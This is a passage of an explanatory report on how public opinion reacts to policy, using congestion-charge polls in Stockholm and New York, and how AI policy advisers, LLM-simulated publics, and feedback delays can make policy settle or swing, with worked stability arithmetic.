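This is better evidence than most spending surveys because the question had people judge the charge itself, before and after it existed, instead of saying whether they wanted more or less than they had. The standard economic analysis of such a charge assumes that drivers have fixed preferences and weigh what they pay against the time they save and the use of the revenue. That analysis cannot explain the rise unless people had been wrong about the effects.

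Eliasson's surveys do not support the explanation politicians and commentators usually gave, that people came to favor the charge because they saw it work. Beliefs about its effect on traffic improved somewhat in 2006, but by 2010 they were back to about their 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, the share in favor more than tripled from its lowest point. Support also rose among people who never paid, and it rose from 15% to 53% among those who paid often.

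Eliasson offers several other explanations without claiming to settle the matter. Some feared problems, such as overcrowded trains, never occurred. People may have come to see the charge as an environmental measure instead of a tax. They may also prefer whatever arrangement already exists. If so, an adviser could find the public content with or without a charge, depending on which was already in place.

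Asking people whether they had changed their minds would not have helped much, because people do not reliably remember what they used to think. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive that year, but only 13% said so when a survey the next year asked about the same period. People's reports of their own driving were also inaccurate, implying that private car trips into the charging zone had fallen by 5 to 10% when traffic counts showed a fall of about 30%. An adviser would therefore need surveys from before the policy began.

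*Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, which covers Stockholm and Gothenburg, reports that support rose after each city introduced charges and then declined slightly after revisions to the systems. Stockholm's politicians had agreed in 2013 to raise the charge substantially. If that increase caused the decline there, people had accepted the original charge and then reacted against a higher one, so the same policy produced both kinds of feedback.

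### Congestion charges in New York

New York began charging most cars $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025. A month earlier, Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2024) found that 51% of the state's voters opposed the plan and 29% supported it. In New York City, 56% of voters opposed it. NY1 (2025) reported that by March 2025, city voters preferred to keep the toll by 42% to 35%. The transit authority's policy chief told Streetsblog NYC (2025) that residents supported the toll because they had experienced its benefits.

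However, the pollsters had changed their question. In December they asked whether voters supported bringing the toll back. In 2025 they presented Governor Kathy Hochul's view that the toll was working and Trump's view that it was an unfair tax on commuters, then asked whether it should remain or be eliminated. Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025) shows no steady rise in support on the new question. A poll by the Partnership for New York City, a business group, shows how much the wording could affect the answers.

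| Statewide poll | Question | For the toll | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siena, December 2024 | Support or oppose bringing it back | 29% | 51% |
| Partnership, soon after launch | Support or oppose | 27% | 47% |
| Partnership, same poll | Should Trump allow it to continue | 59% | Not reported |
| Siena, March 2025 | Remain or be eliminated | 33% | 40% |
| Siena, May 2025 | Remain or be eliminated | 39% | 41% |
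| Siena, June 2025 | Remain or be eliminated | 37% | 44% |

The two polls that asked about support or opposition gave almost the same result before and after the launch. Between March and June, support for keeping the toll and support for eliminating it each rose by 4 points, less than the polls' margin of error. The 59% may include people who disliked the toll but did not want a president to overrule the state, or who were reluctant to undo something already in place.

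New York resembles Stockholm in that support for the toll fell before it began. Streetsblog NYC's *Poll* (2019) put support at 52% of state residents in January 2019, when the toll was still a distant idea. A later rise is harder to establish. In January 2026, WNYC's *Congestion Pricing One Year Later* reported that the political uproar had largely faded, and Bloomberg Government's *NYC Taxis and Buses Pick Up Speed With Congestion Toll* (2026) gave the transit authority's estimate that traffic had fallen by about 11%. But less uproar can mean that opponents have given up, so an adviser should not count it as approval.

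### What decides the direction

How visible a benefit is affects whether people connect it with the government. In Jacobs and Mettler's panel, people with government insurance had about four times the odds of reporting a greater effect on their access to care, compared with people insured through an employer. Mortgage tax breaks are worth a great deal to homeowners, many of whom don't think of them as a government benefit. The American welfare reform of 1996 imposed the work requirements and time limits that the public had asked for, yet Soss and Sanford Schram found no increase in support for welfare spending afterwards. One likely reason is that most people had no contact with the program.

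Larsen found no evidence across the 94 effects that personal experience makes feedback stronger, though few of the studies had followed people through a change in a policy they used.

Who pays seems to affect the level of support more than whether support rises or falls. In Stockholm, frequent payers were the least favorable group in every survey that recorded how often people paid, but their opinion moved in the same direction as everyone else's. In New York, suburban voters favored eliminating the toll by 58% to 29% in June 2025, while more city voters wanted to keep it than end it.

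Party conflict can prevent opinion from settling. Sweden's national parties promised to respect the Stockholm referendum on the congestion charge. The center-right majorities elected the same day had opposed the charge, but before bringing it back they negotiated a large transport package partly funded by its revenue, which gave them a reason to keep it. New York's toll, by contrast, remained a dispute between a Democratic governor and a Republican president. Democrats wanted to keep it by 51% to 30%, while three-quarters of Republicans wanted it gone. The Affordable Care Act had also divided the parties from the start, which may be why new benefits did so little for its popularity in the first four years.

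The same policy can appear to gain or lose support depending on when researchers measure opinion. Support for the Stockholm congestion charge fell before it began, rose for about two years and then levelled off. A researcher would have found falling support by comparing 2004 with 2005, but rising support by comparing 2005 with 2007.

### The arithmetic of a moving ideal

In the earlier example where spending and the ideal met at 90, they met halfway because each moved by the same share of the gap. The shares can also differ. Let the adviser close a share g of the gap each year, while the ideal moves by a share h:

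next policy = policy + g × (ideal − policy)

next ideal = ideal + h × (policy − ideal)

When h is positive, people get used to what they have, and their ideal moves toward existing policy, as may have happened with the Stockholm charge. When h is negative, their ideal moves away from existing policy, so people who have less than they want come to want even more, and people who have more than they want come to want even less.

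Health spending might start at 80 billion, with an ideal of 100 billion and a gain of 0.3. If h is 0.1, spending rises to 86 in the first year and the ideal falls to 98, which narrows the gap from 20 to 12. In the second year spending reaches 89.6 and the ideal falls to 96.8, and the two eventually meet at 95. If h is −0.1, spending also rises to 86 in the first year, but the ideal rises to 102, and the two eventually meet at 110.

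The meeting point can be calculated directly. Each year policy moves by g times the gap, and the ideal moves by h times the gap in the opposite direction. The two movements cancel in the sum h × policy + g × ideal, so this sum never changes. When policy and the ideal are finally equal, it is (g + h) times their common level. That gives

resting point = (h × starting policy + g × starting ideal) / (g + h)

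With h at 0.1, this is (8 + 30) / 0.4 = 95. With h at −0.1, it is (−8 + 30) / 0.2 = 110.

Spending reaches a resting point only if the gap shrinks. Each year the gap is multiplied by 1 − g − h. If h is −0.3 and g is 0.3, the gap stays at 20, and spending rises by 6 billion every year without catching up to what the public wants. If h is lower still, the gap grows each year even though the adviser keeps recommending increases.

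The resting point also depends on the gain, which the adviser's designers choose.

| Gain (g) | Resting point if h = 0.1 | Resting point if h = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | None |
| 0.3 | 95 | 110 |
| 0.6 | 97.1 | 104 |
| 0.9 | 98 | 102.5 |

A public that initially wants spending of 100 billion can end up content with 90 if the adviser acts slowly, or with 98 if it acts quickly. Acting slowly gives people more time to get used to low spending, or to become more dissatisfied with it, so their ideal moves further before policy reaches it.

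Larsen's review gives no value for h, but it suggests that most policies move opinion only a little. A small h can still matter if the adviser's gain is low. With h at 0.02 and a gain of 0.3, spending settles at 98.75, close to the original ideal. Lowering the gain to 0.05 makes it settle at about 94. Designers may choose a low gain to avoid overshooting when surveys are out of date, but this gives existing policy more influence over what people want.

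Treating h as constant is a simplification. People may react to a change in policy more than to its level, and they may get used to a new benefit faster than to a new charge. The adviser also cannot learn h for a policy it never tries. In Stockholm, the Green Party insisted on a trial of the charge, and politicians scheduled the referendum after it. An adviser following the 2005 survey, in which 34% were in favor, would have recommended cancelling the charge, and no later survey would have shown that most people could come to support it.

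## How AI systems read public preferences and turn them into advice

The 2005 Stockholm survey recorded only the opinions of people who had never paid a congestion charge. How well an AI system handles preferences that react to policy depends on what it records about people. It matters whether they asked for more or less than they have now or named a specific level, when they said it, and whether the system updates its record of their preferences after a policy takes effect. Governments already use AI to read public comments, but systems that draft policies or design rules for dividing money are mostly research prototypes.

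### Tools in government use

In May 2025 the British government announced the first live use of Consult, an AI tool that sorts responses to public consultations. The Scottish Government had received more than 2,000 responses to a consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Consult grouped them into themes, and Scottish officials checked the results. Anthis and colleagues mention that, also in 2025, the city government of Washington, D.C., deployed a platform called Deliberation.io to help run public discussions.

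A tool like Consult identifies themes in free-text responses and lists the responses that belong to each. Its output is meant to match what careful human readers would produce, and officials still decide what to do. People comment on a single proposal, so the tool gets no information on whether they want more of an existing policy or what level they would choose. They also comment before the policy begins, so the tool receives their later opinions only if the government consults again.

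### Drafting policy with a simulated public

*Creating a Cooperative AI Policymaking Platform through Open Source Collaboration* (2024) describes a prototype that drafts policy from a stated problem. The software turns the problem into goals, retrieves background documents and has a language model write a draft. It then assesses the draft for feasibility, realism and bipartisan appeal.

RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small pilot in which a language model played stakeholders who criticized a draft strategy for reducing violent crime and suggested changes. The model kept the changes that better satisfied the stated requirements, and the simulated stakeholders then reviewed the new version. The final draft was more detailed and closer to the evidence than one requested in a single step. RAND considered such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion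 among people.

The system in *Policy Dreamer* generates a set of policies, collects preferences from a group of real people, and refines the policies with simulated feedback. To find popular policies that differ from one another, it uses evolutionary search, which maintains many candidates at once, alters them and keeps those that do well. In tests on health care, gun control and social media regulation, up to 25% of its policies were new compared with a set written by experts. However, its policies did not cover the experts' full range, particularly on controversial or emerging issues.

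Simulated people may be too easily satisfied. In an early experiment, Anthis and colleagues had AI agents write policy statements on behalf of simulated citizens in 1,000 discussions. Every discussion ended at the earliest point the rules allowed, because the agents already agreed.

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) say in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* that researchers also rarely compare such simulations with what later happened. They collected 1,260 real AI policies and had models predict which would pass, whom they would affect and whether they would help or harm. Models trained for the task, with all the evidence in one place, did better than groups of agents that divided the work.

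Even accurate feedback in this loop would be limited, because it concerns a policy nobody has lived under yet. If Policy Dreamer had simulated Stockholm residents as they were just before the congestion charge trial, they would probably have rejected most drafts that included a charge, and the search would have discarded those drafts.

### Agents that speak for individuals

Anthis and colleagues tested a way to keep individual people in the process. In their November 2026 study, 746 Americans each helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, such as limits on government surveillance or consent for the use of personal data. Each participant went through three processes in random order. In one, the participant joined a written discussion with four AI agents playing other citizens. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then argued for them in a discussion among agents.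 In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without discussion.

On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 on average for taking part themselves, 6.9 for having an agent represent them and 6.1 for the single AI. Representation by an agent therefore closed just over half of the gap between the single AI and taking part in person. It closed 68% of the gap on a longer satisfaction questionnaire and 82% on a questionnaire about fairness. These ratings cover only how people felt about the process. No budget took effect, so the study could not measure how they would have felt about the result a year later.

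The budget task records something close to an ideal level. Participants stated the share they wanted for each priority, and a larger share for one meant less for the others, unlike in the usual survey question on spending. However, because the budget was fixed, the task cannot show whether they would have preferred a larger total.

Participants' preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points over a direct discussion and 13.9 when an agent represented them. An agent that argues from an interview at the start may therefore represent a view that the person no longer holds by the end. It is hard to say how much of the change in budgets was persuasion, because the study had no group that simply answered twice with no discussion or representation in between.

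An agent's results also depend on how its owner instructs it. In 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, the researchers measured how much of the final budget matched what each person wanted. If a person wants to split the money 40–30–20–10 and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the two budgets share 80 points. People got closer to their preferred budget when they told their agents to write longer messages, to cooperate less or to state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerated numbers helped less than honest ones. An adviser that treated the final budget as the public's ideal would be measuring these tactics too. If people learned the tactics from one round to the next, the apparent ideal could change even if their real preferences stayed the same.

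### Rules designed by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score for each and adjusts toward those that score better. Researchers have used it to design rules for sharing money.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues had groups of four people play an investment game for real money. Players began with unequal sums and chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew and paid out under some rule. The researchers trained simulated players to contribute and vote as the real ones had. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. When new groups of people played under this rule and a standard alternative, a majority voted for the AI's rule. It partly made up for the unequal starting sums and paid little to players who contributed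 little of their money.

People voted after playing under both rules, so they judged from experience, as Stockholm's voters did in their referendum. The simulated players also reacted to a rule by contributing more or less. But they always reacted as the real players had during a short game, and a short game provides little evidence of how people get used to a policy over several years.

The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues published in 2020, designed income taxes for a simulated economy. Simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses, while a planner set their tax rates. The planner was scored on income equality multiplied by total production, and it scored 16% higher than a standard formula from tax economics. The workers learned to change how they worked in response to the tax rates. But the researchers decided how much equality should count when they chose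 the score, without asking the workers or any real person how much tax or equality they wanted.

Later projects took more account of people's preferences. In 2025 Koster and colleagues used a similar method in a game where players decide how much of a shared resource to give back. They studied the rule the AI had learned and wrote a simpler one that players liked better. In the *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues replaced the AI Economist's workers with language-model characters based on US census statistics. In one version the characters voted at intervals, though a language model still generated their votes.

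Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, built a prototype that allows for changing values. It learns a small number of dimensions along which people's preferences differ and describes each person by a weight on each dimension. A "jury" of these personal models ranks possible decisions, and a voting rule picks the winner. Later, the designers ask a new group of people a few questions and estimate new weights, keeping the same dimensions. Freedman tested this on simulated people with values meant to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries.

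| System | What it records about people | When people gave their answers | Does its picture of people change after a policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | Comments on a proposal | Before the decision | Only if the government consults again |
| Policy Dreamer | Preferences about policy on an issue | Before the final draft | No real feedback after a policy begins |
| Anthis and colleagues | Preferred shares of a fixed budget | Before and after each process | No policy took effect |
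| Democratic AI | Votes between two rules | After playing under both | Simulated players change their contributions, in a set way |
| AI Economist | No stated preferences | No answers | Workers change their behavior but keep the same goals |
| Freedman | Choices between pairs of options | At the start and at each update | Yes, when designers collect new answers |

If the public came to accept a congestion charge, Freedman's system would update to reflect that, but it does not record why people's answers changed. It would update in the same way if its own decisions had changed them. It could also miss a new kind of disagreement that the original dimensions do not capture.

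### How closely simulated publics match real ones

Several of these systems need a language model to stand in for the public. Researchers can have the model answer as one person at a time, or ask it what percentage of a group would choose each answer. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods on 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans, divided into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. Asking for percentages matched the survey responses more closely in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. When the model answered as individuals, its answers varied far less than those of real people. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and now old, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the accuracy of either.

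Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express accuracy in interviews. A simulation is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people:

r = V / G

V is the variance of one person's answer, averaged over the questions, and G is the simulation's average squared error. For a question that splits people 60 to 40, V is 0.48, and a sample of 100 people typically misses the true split by about 5 percentage points.

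The researchers tested 16 models on 250 questions from polls in nine countries. The polls took place between October 1 and November 6, 2026, after the models' training ended, so no model could have memorized the results. The models predicted the results about as accurately as polls of between 7 and 49 respondents would. On a 60–40 question, that means a typical error of about 19 points for the weakest model and 7 for the strongest. Errors of that size could easily hide a reaction like the 2.4-point drop in net support that followed $100 billion of extra social spending.

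Adding more models hardly helps, because they make the same mistakes. On the new polls, all sixteen together were as informative as 50 respondents, and the best one alone was as informative as 49. On older surveys, when the best model missed by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. An adviser that used one model to check another would often mistake a shared error for confirmation.

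For 44 questions that a weekly American poll had repeated, the previous result, typically 12 days old, was as informative as a sample of 286 respondents. The models on their own were equivalent to between 18 and 86 respondents, so an adviser would have done better to assume that opinion had not changed than to rely on a model alone. The best model reached 390 when given the earlier result, but it changed that result by less than one point on average. Opinion is more likely to hold steady over two weeks without a major policy change, and these polls did not test how the public reacts to a new law.

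Real survey answers can also correct simulated ones. To estimate opinion in one group, such as older voters, Bang and colleagues took the real result for the whole population and added the model's predicted difference between that group and everyone else. Errors common to both predictions cancelled out, which made the estimates as accurate as those from a survey with 1.9 to 4.9 times as many respondents.

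An adviser could try the same correction over time. Suppose the last real poll found 55% in favor of a policy, while the model estimates 48% for that date and 45% for today. The corrected estimate is 55 + (45 − 48) = 52%. A constant error in the model would cancel out, but the model's estimate of how much opinion had changed would still have to be accurate.

### Whether simulated publics change when real ones do

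Language models are much worse at tracking how a country's opinions change than at describing them at one moment. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) collected 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries, with each pair covering the same question in the same country in two different years between 1985 and 2022. They gave six models the year and asked them to predict the answers. In at least 80% of the pairs where opinion had shifted, both of a model's predictions were closer to the real result from one year than to the result from the other. Each prediction was closer to its own year's result in only 9 to 15% of these pairs.

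The models were least reliable on politics. For large shifts in opinion about democracy and social inequality, they predicted the right direction only about half the time, compared with 82 to 94% for family and personal life. They also predicted noticeable changes in about a third of the cases where opinion had hardly moved. An adviser using them could miss real reactions to policy or report reactions that never happened.

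When a prompt does not name a year, it is also unclear which period's public a model is simulating. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) raises the possibility that models blend opinions from several periods. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) compared four recent models with surveys of cultural values in 40 countries. On average, a model's portrayal of a country best matched a survey taken 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one.

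A thermostatic response often shows up as a reversal of opinion. Daryani and colleagues studied cultural values, which had clearly reversed direction in six of their countries. The models reproduced the reversal in four of the 24 combinations of country and model. The study did not measure spending preferences, and its survey data end in 2023, so it did not test the models on events after their training. If anything, that made the test easier, since the training data could have included accounts of the changes the models failed to reproduce.

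Access to current news does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared daily predictions from nine model configurations with five polls during the 2024 US election. All nine overestimated how favorably voters saw Kamala Harris, and the median prediction was 10 to 15 points too high. Versions with internet access were not consistently more accurate. These models are now old, and some had finished training before Harris became the Democratic candidate.

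Simulated people can also react wrongly to information. In 2019, the America in One Room project surveyed 526 voters before and after they read balanced briefings and discussed policy. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave similar briefings to simulated versions of the participants and asked both groups how they viewed people in the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher scores meant more hostility.

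| Participants | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

The comparison is not exact, because the real voters also talked to one another. But discussion does not explain why GPT-5.1's simulated voters became 0.75 points less hostile when articles on subjects such as pasta and gardening replaced the briefing. The result suggests that asking again, with almost any text in between, can change simulated voters' answers more than a real briefing changes real voters' answers.

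Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026), in *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, built a simulation with a feedback loop. They turned 514 German survey respondents into agents and asked the agents, over 16 simulated quarters, whether they would vote for a party that wanted to phase out new gasoline and diesel cars. Each quarter, the agents saw how much support the policy had in their state and in the country before answering again.

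Support rose even when the researchers introduced no outside events. In one version with German prompts, most agents that started in the middle of the six-point scale ended at the top. In a similar version in English, they ended more spread out. The policy had not begun, and the prompt language affected how far the agents moved. An adviser that trusted the simulation would still conclude that Germans were coming to accept the policy, as Stockholm's residents did with their charge.

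### Changed answers without a changed policy

Surveying real people again avoids these problems, but people do not always give the same answer twice. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured this in decisions about kidney transplants, where AI already helps to match patients with donors. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, based on eight facts such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and expected years of life gained. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session.

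The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to the same case about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were more consistent when nearly all the facts favored one patient than when some facts favored each.

The rules for allocating kidneys stayed the same between sessions, so these changes in people's answers could not be a reaction to policy. The researchers point out that the changes were not simply random either. People changed their answers more often when they found a choice hard or weighed many facts, and some seemed to simplify their reasoning as they went along. For an adviser measuring a policy's effect, though, all these changes are noise, because they would have happened without the policy.

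An adviser can most easily mistake the noise for a reaction when it follows the same people over time. Suppose 800 people in a panel of 1,000 support a policy and 200 oppose it, and each answer has a 10% chance of not matching the person's real view. In the first survey, 740 people say they support the policy and 260 say they oppose it. Of those 260, 80 are supporters whose answers didn't match their real view.

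In the second survey, 72 of these 80 say they are in favor, as do 18 of the 180 real opponents. An adviser that watched only the 260 apparent opponents, to see whether they were getting used to the policy, would conclude that 90 of them, or 35%, had come to support it, although nobody had changed their mind. It would miss the 90 apparent supporters who seemed to turn against the policy over the same period. The overall result would stay at 740 to 260.

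In a small panel, the overall result can also change. With 100 people and the same 10% chance, the share in favor would typically differ by about 4 points between two surveys, and net support by about 8.

Systems that model each person are especially likely to treat inconsistent answers as a change in values when they update, because they draw conclusions from very few answers. Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a person's weights. If people are as inconsistent as they were about kidneys, one or two of those ten answers could be atypical.

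## When the loop settles and when it swings

An AI policy adviser can keep policy swinging even when every survey is accurate, if it reacts too strongly or its surveys are out of date. The arithmetic is simplest when the public's ideal level of health spending stays at 100 billion whatever the government does, so that all the movement comes from the adviser.

### Gain and delay

When the survey is fresh, the loop settles for any gain g between 0 and 2, which leaves designers a lot of room for error. Each step multiplies the gap between ideal and actual spending by 1 − g. With a gain of 1.5, a gap of 20 billion becomes −10 and then 5, so spending goes from 80 to 110, 95 and 102.5 as it settles. With a gain of 2, the gap changes sign without shrinking, and spending alternates between 80 and 120 indefinitely. Any higher gain makes each overshoot larger than the last.

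Delay removes most of that room. If measured opinion lags d steps behind the policy people are living under, the rule becomes

next policy = current policy + g × (100 − policy d steps ago)

The table follows spending, in billions, when every survey is one year old.

| Year | g = 0.25 | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 85 | 90 | 100 | 104 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 120 | 128 |
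| 3 | 93.8 | 105 | 120 | 123.2 |
| 4 | 96.3 | 105 | 100 | 89.6 |
| 5 | 97.8 | 102.5 | 80 | 61.8 |
| 6 | 98.8 | 100 | 80 | 74.2 |
| 7 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 100 | 120.1 |
| 8 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 120 | 151.0 |

With a gain of 0.5, spending reaches the public's ideal in the second year. But the adviser is still using a survey from when spending was 90 billion, so it adds another 5 billion. Spending peaks at 105 billion and settles after a few small swings. With a gain of 1, spending repeats the same cycle every six years. With a gain of 1.2, it climbs to 128 billion, falls to 62 billion and then climbs to 151 billion, even though the public's ideal hasn't changed.

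The limit for a one-year delay follows from a short calculation. Let x be the distance of spending from 100. The rule then becomes

next x = x − g × previous x

If x changes by the same factor, λ, every year, then λ must satisfy λ² − λ + g = 0. The product of the two solutions is g. When g is above 0.25, both solutions are complex numbers, so spending swings around the ideal. Both have size √g, so the swings shrink if g is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. When g is 0.25 or less, spending approaches 100 without overshooting.

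Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, gives the limit for any delay. The loop settles if and only if

0 < g < 2 cos(dπ / (2d + 1))

Matsunaga credits this formula to Levin and May, who published it in a population biology journal in 1976, and to later work by Kuruklis.

| Delay in steps (d) | The loop settles if g is below | No overshoot if g is at most | Length of the cycle at the limit |
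|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 10 steps |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 14 steps |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 18 steps |

For long delays, the highest gain at which the loop still settles is close to π / (2d + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves it. The delay d is the whole time between a change in policy and its appearance in the adviser's data. If people take two years to notice a change and the survey is another year old, d is 3, and a gain of 0.5 is too high.

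An adviser that acts more often without getting fresher surveys can make the problem worse. Suppose a gain of 0.5 works well with yearly decisions and year-old surveys, and designers then let the adviser revise spending every quarter without changing the gain or the surveys. The delay is now four steps instead of one, and the limit on the gain drops from 1 to 0.35. Spending passes 100 after two quarters, reaches 135 after a year and a half, and falls below 45 before the end of the fourth year. Updating a recommendation takes little effort with AI, so designers could easily make this mistake.

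The effective gain can also be higher than designers chose, because demand in one area of social spending can depend on the total. Suppose the total across four areas is 20 billion below what people want, so they ask for more in all four. An adviser with a gain of 0.3 that treats each area's answers as a separate shortfall of 20 billion will add 6 billion to each, or 24 billion altogether. Its effective gain is 1.2, which produces the growing swings in the first table.

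Even below the limit, a loop can take a long time to settle. With a one-year delay, swings shrink by half in two years if the gain is 0.5, but in about 27 years if it is 0.95. An official with a decade or two of data could not tell the slower loop from one that will swing forever.

### A democracy that responds late

The physicist Claudius Gros (2017), in *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics*, studied the same problem for whole political systems. The model has two quantities. D is the state of a country's democracy, and V is the values of its electorate, roughly how much democracy people want. Both are relative measures that equal 1 when the system is in balance. They change according to

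T_D × dD/dt = V(t − T) − D(t)

T_V × dV/dt = σ(D(t)) − V(t)

σ(D) = 2 / (1 + exp(β(D − 1)))

In the first equation, institutions move toward the values people held T years ago, because voters must wait for elections and governments take time to act. In the second, values move toward σ(D), which falls as D rises. The more democratic participation people have, the less they want a further increase, much as in the thermostat comparison. The sensitivity, β, sets how sharply σ(D) falls. Near the balance point, a 1% rise in D lowers it by β/2 percent.

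Gros set T_D, the time institutions need to adapt, at 4 years, and T_V, the time over which basic values fade, at 15. The 15-year figure came from surveys in which over 70% of Americans born around 1930, but only about 30% of those born in 1980 or later, called it essential to live in a democracy. With a delay of exactly four years, lasting cycles begin at a sensitivity of about 11.4. At a sensitivity of 5, the system returns to balance over about two decades, and at 10 it returns extremely slowly. At 20 it never settles, and democracy and values keep cycling with a period of 24.5 years.

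A single fixed delay is unrealistic, since governments respond to some demands quickly and to others after many years. Gros therefore also varied the delays. In one version, they were spread evenly between zero and eight years. In another, recent values counted most, and older ones counted less and less but never dropped out.

| Delay between values and institutions | Sensitivity at which lasting cycles begin |
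|---|---|
| Exactly four years | 11.4 |
| Evenly spread, four years on average | 13.7 |
| Mostly recent, four years on average | 24.1 |
| Exactly one year | About 40 |
| Mostly recent, one year on average | 50.7 |

Spreading the delays helps the loop settle because responses to different years partly cancel. Averaging surveys of different ages in the adviser's rule has a similar effect. If the rule averages a new survey with surveys that are one and two years old, the average age is one year, but the loop settles for gains up to 1.5, compared with 1 for a single one-year-old survey.

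Gros converts these sensitivities into the time opinion takes to react, which is 2T_V / β. When the delays are mostly recent and average four years, cycles begin if opinion reacts within about 15 months. If the average delay is one year, they begin if opinion reacts within about 7 months. Gros suggests that Western democracies may already have crossed this threshold as opinion has sped up.

That suggestion goes well beyond the evidence. The model reduces a country to two numbers, and nobody has measured its sensitivity for a real electorate. Gros points to Australian polls in which values swung with a period of about 20 years, but the data began in the early 1990s and cover little more than one swing. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) found that cultural change has sped up, and suggested that politics may have too. But hit songs are weak evidence of how quickly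 people change their minds about taxes or immigration. The model is more useful for comparing the effects of delay and strength of reaction than for predicting when a crisis will happen.

An AI policy adviser could steady policy by shortening the delay, for example by processing surveys and consultation responses in days. Reducing the average delay from four years to one roughly doubles how sensitive the public can be before policy starts to swing, from 24 to 51. But an adviser could also unsettle policy by making the government respond more strongly. In Gros's model, institutions follow values one for one, and stability near the balance point depends on the public's sensitivity multiplied by the strength of the government's response. If an adviser cut the delay to one year but made the government respond twice as strongly, the limit would be about 25, barely above the original 24.

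Stability also depends on which part of the process speeds up. If institutions still act on values from exactly four years ago, but adapt to them in one year instead of four, the limit rises only from 11.4 to about 11.5. Faster drafting and administration would do little for stability if they still relied on old information.

An adviser that learns from experience might not avoid the problem. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which an institution punishes agents after a delay and the agents adapt to the punishment. When the institution responded more sharply, shorter delays were enough to make the system unstable. A regulator trained by reinforcement learning turned runaway behavior into swings of limited size, but did not restore stability. Giving the agents memory helped more. Agents that reacted only to the latest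 signal exploited every quiet period and set off new cycles, while agents that accumulated experience partly resisted these cycles. Simulated rule-breakers are a poor substitute for voters, but a public that judges spending by an impression formed over several years may have some of the same steadying effect. However, that slow impression also adds delay to the adviser's loop.

### Retraining on the reaction

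So far the adviser has followed a fixed rule, but developers usually retrain machine-learning systems as new data arrive. If the system has influenced those data, retraining creates another feedback loop. Juan Perdomo and colleagues described this situation mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). The term refers to prediction in which using the model changes the data later used to judge it.

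*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses two hospital models to illustrate how acting on a prediction can make it either false or true. One model predicts which patients will soon return to the hospital, and staff give those patients extra care that keeps them out. The other predicts which patients will die, and doctors may then withdraw treatment from them, which makes the prediction come true. A thermostatic response resembles the first case, and a public that gets used to whatever policy it has resembles the second.

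Suppose a government sets a program's budget each year at the level an AI model predicts people will support. After living with that budget, people support a level, in billions, of

opinion = 60 − 0.5 × policy

The ideal now moves because a larger program makes people want a smaller one. If the budget starts at 60, people come to support 30. Developers retrain the model on this answer, and the government sets the budget at 30. People then support 45, and in the next two rounds 37.5 and 41.25. Each round halves the distance to 40. The budget settles there because people who live with a budget of 40 also support 40. This is a stable point, meaning that retraining the model on people's reaction to the budget leaves the budget unchanged.

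*Performative Prediction* gives a general condition for this to happen. It involves the model's loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction that training tries to minimize, and can be stated in terms of a feedback strength, ρ:

ρ = sensitivity × smoothness / curvature

Sensitivity is the most the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. Smoothness is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Curvature is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upward around its lowest point. If ρ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point wherever it starts, and the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor with each retraining. In the budget example, the loss is the squared difference between prediction and answer, so smoothness and curvature are equal and ρ is the size of the public's reaction, 0.5.

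If people react more strongly, so that opinion = 60 − 1.2 × policy, a stable point still exists at 60 / 2.2, or about 27.3. But a budget that starts at 30 moves to 24, 31.2, 22.6, 32.9 and 20.5, getting farther from the stable point each time. This happens because each retraining moves the budget all the way to the latest answer. If the government moves only half the distance, the budget goes from 30 to 27, then 27.3, and stays there. Any step smaller than about 0.9 of the distance would also work.

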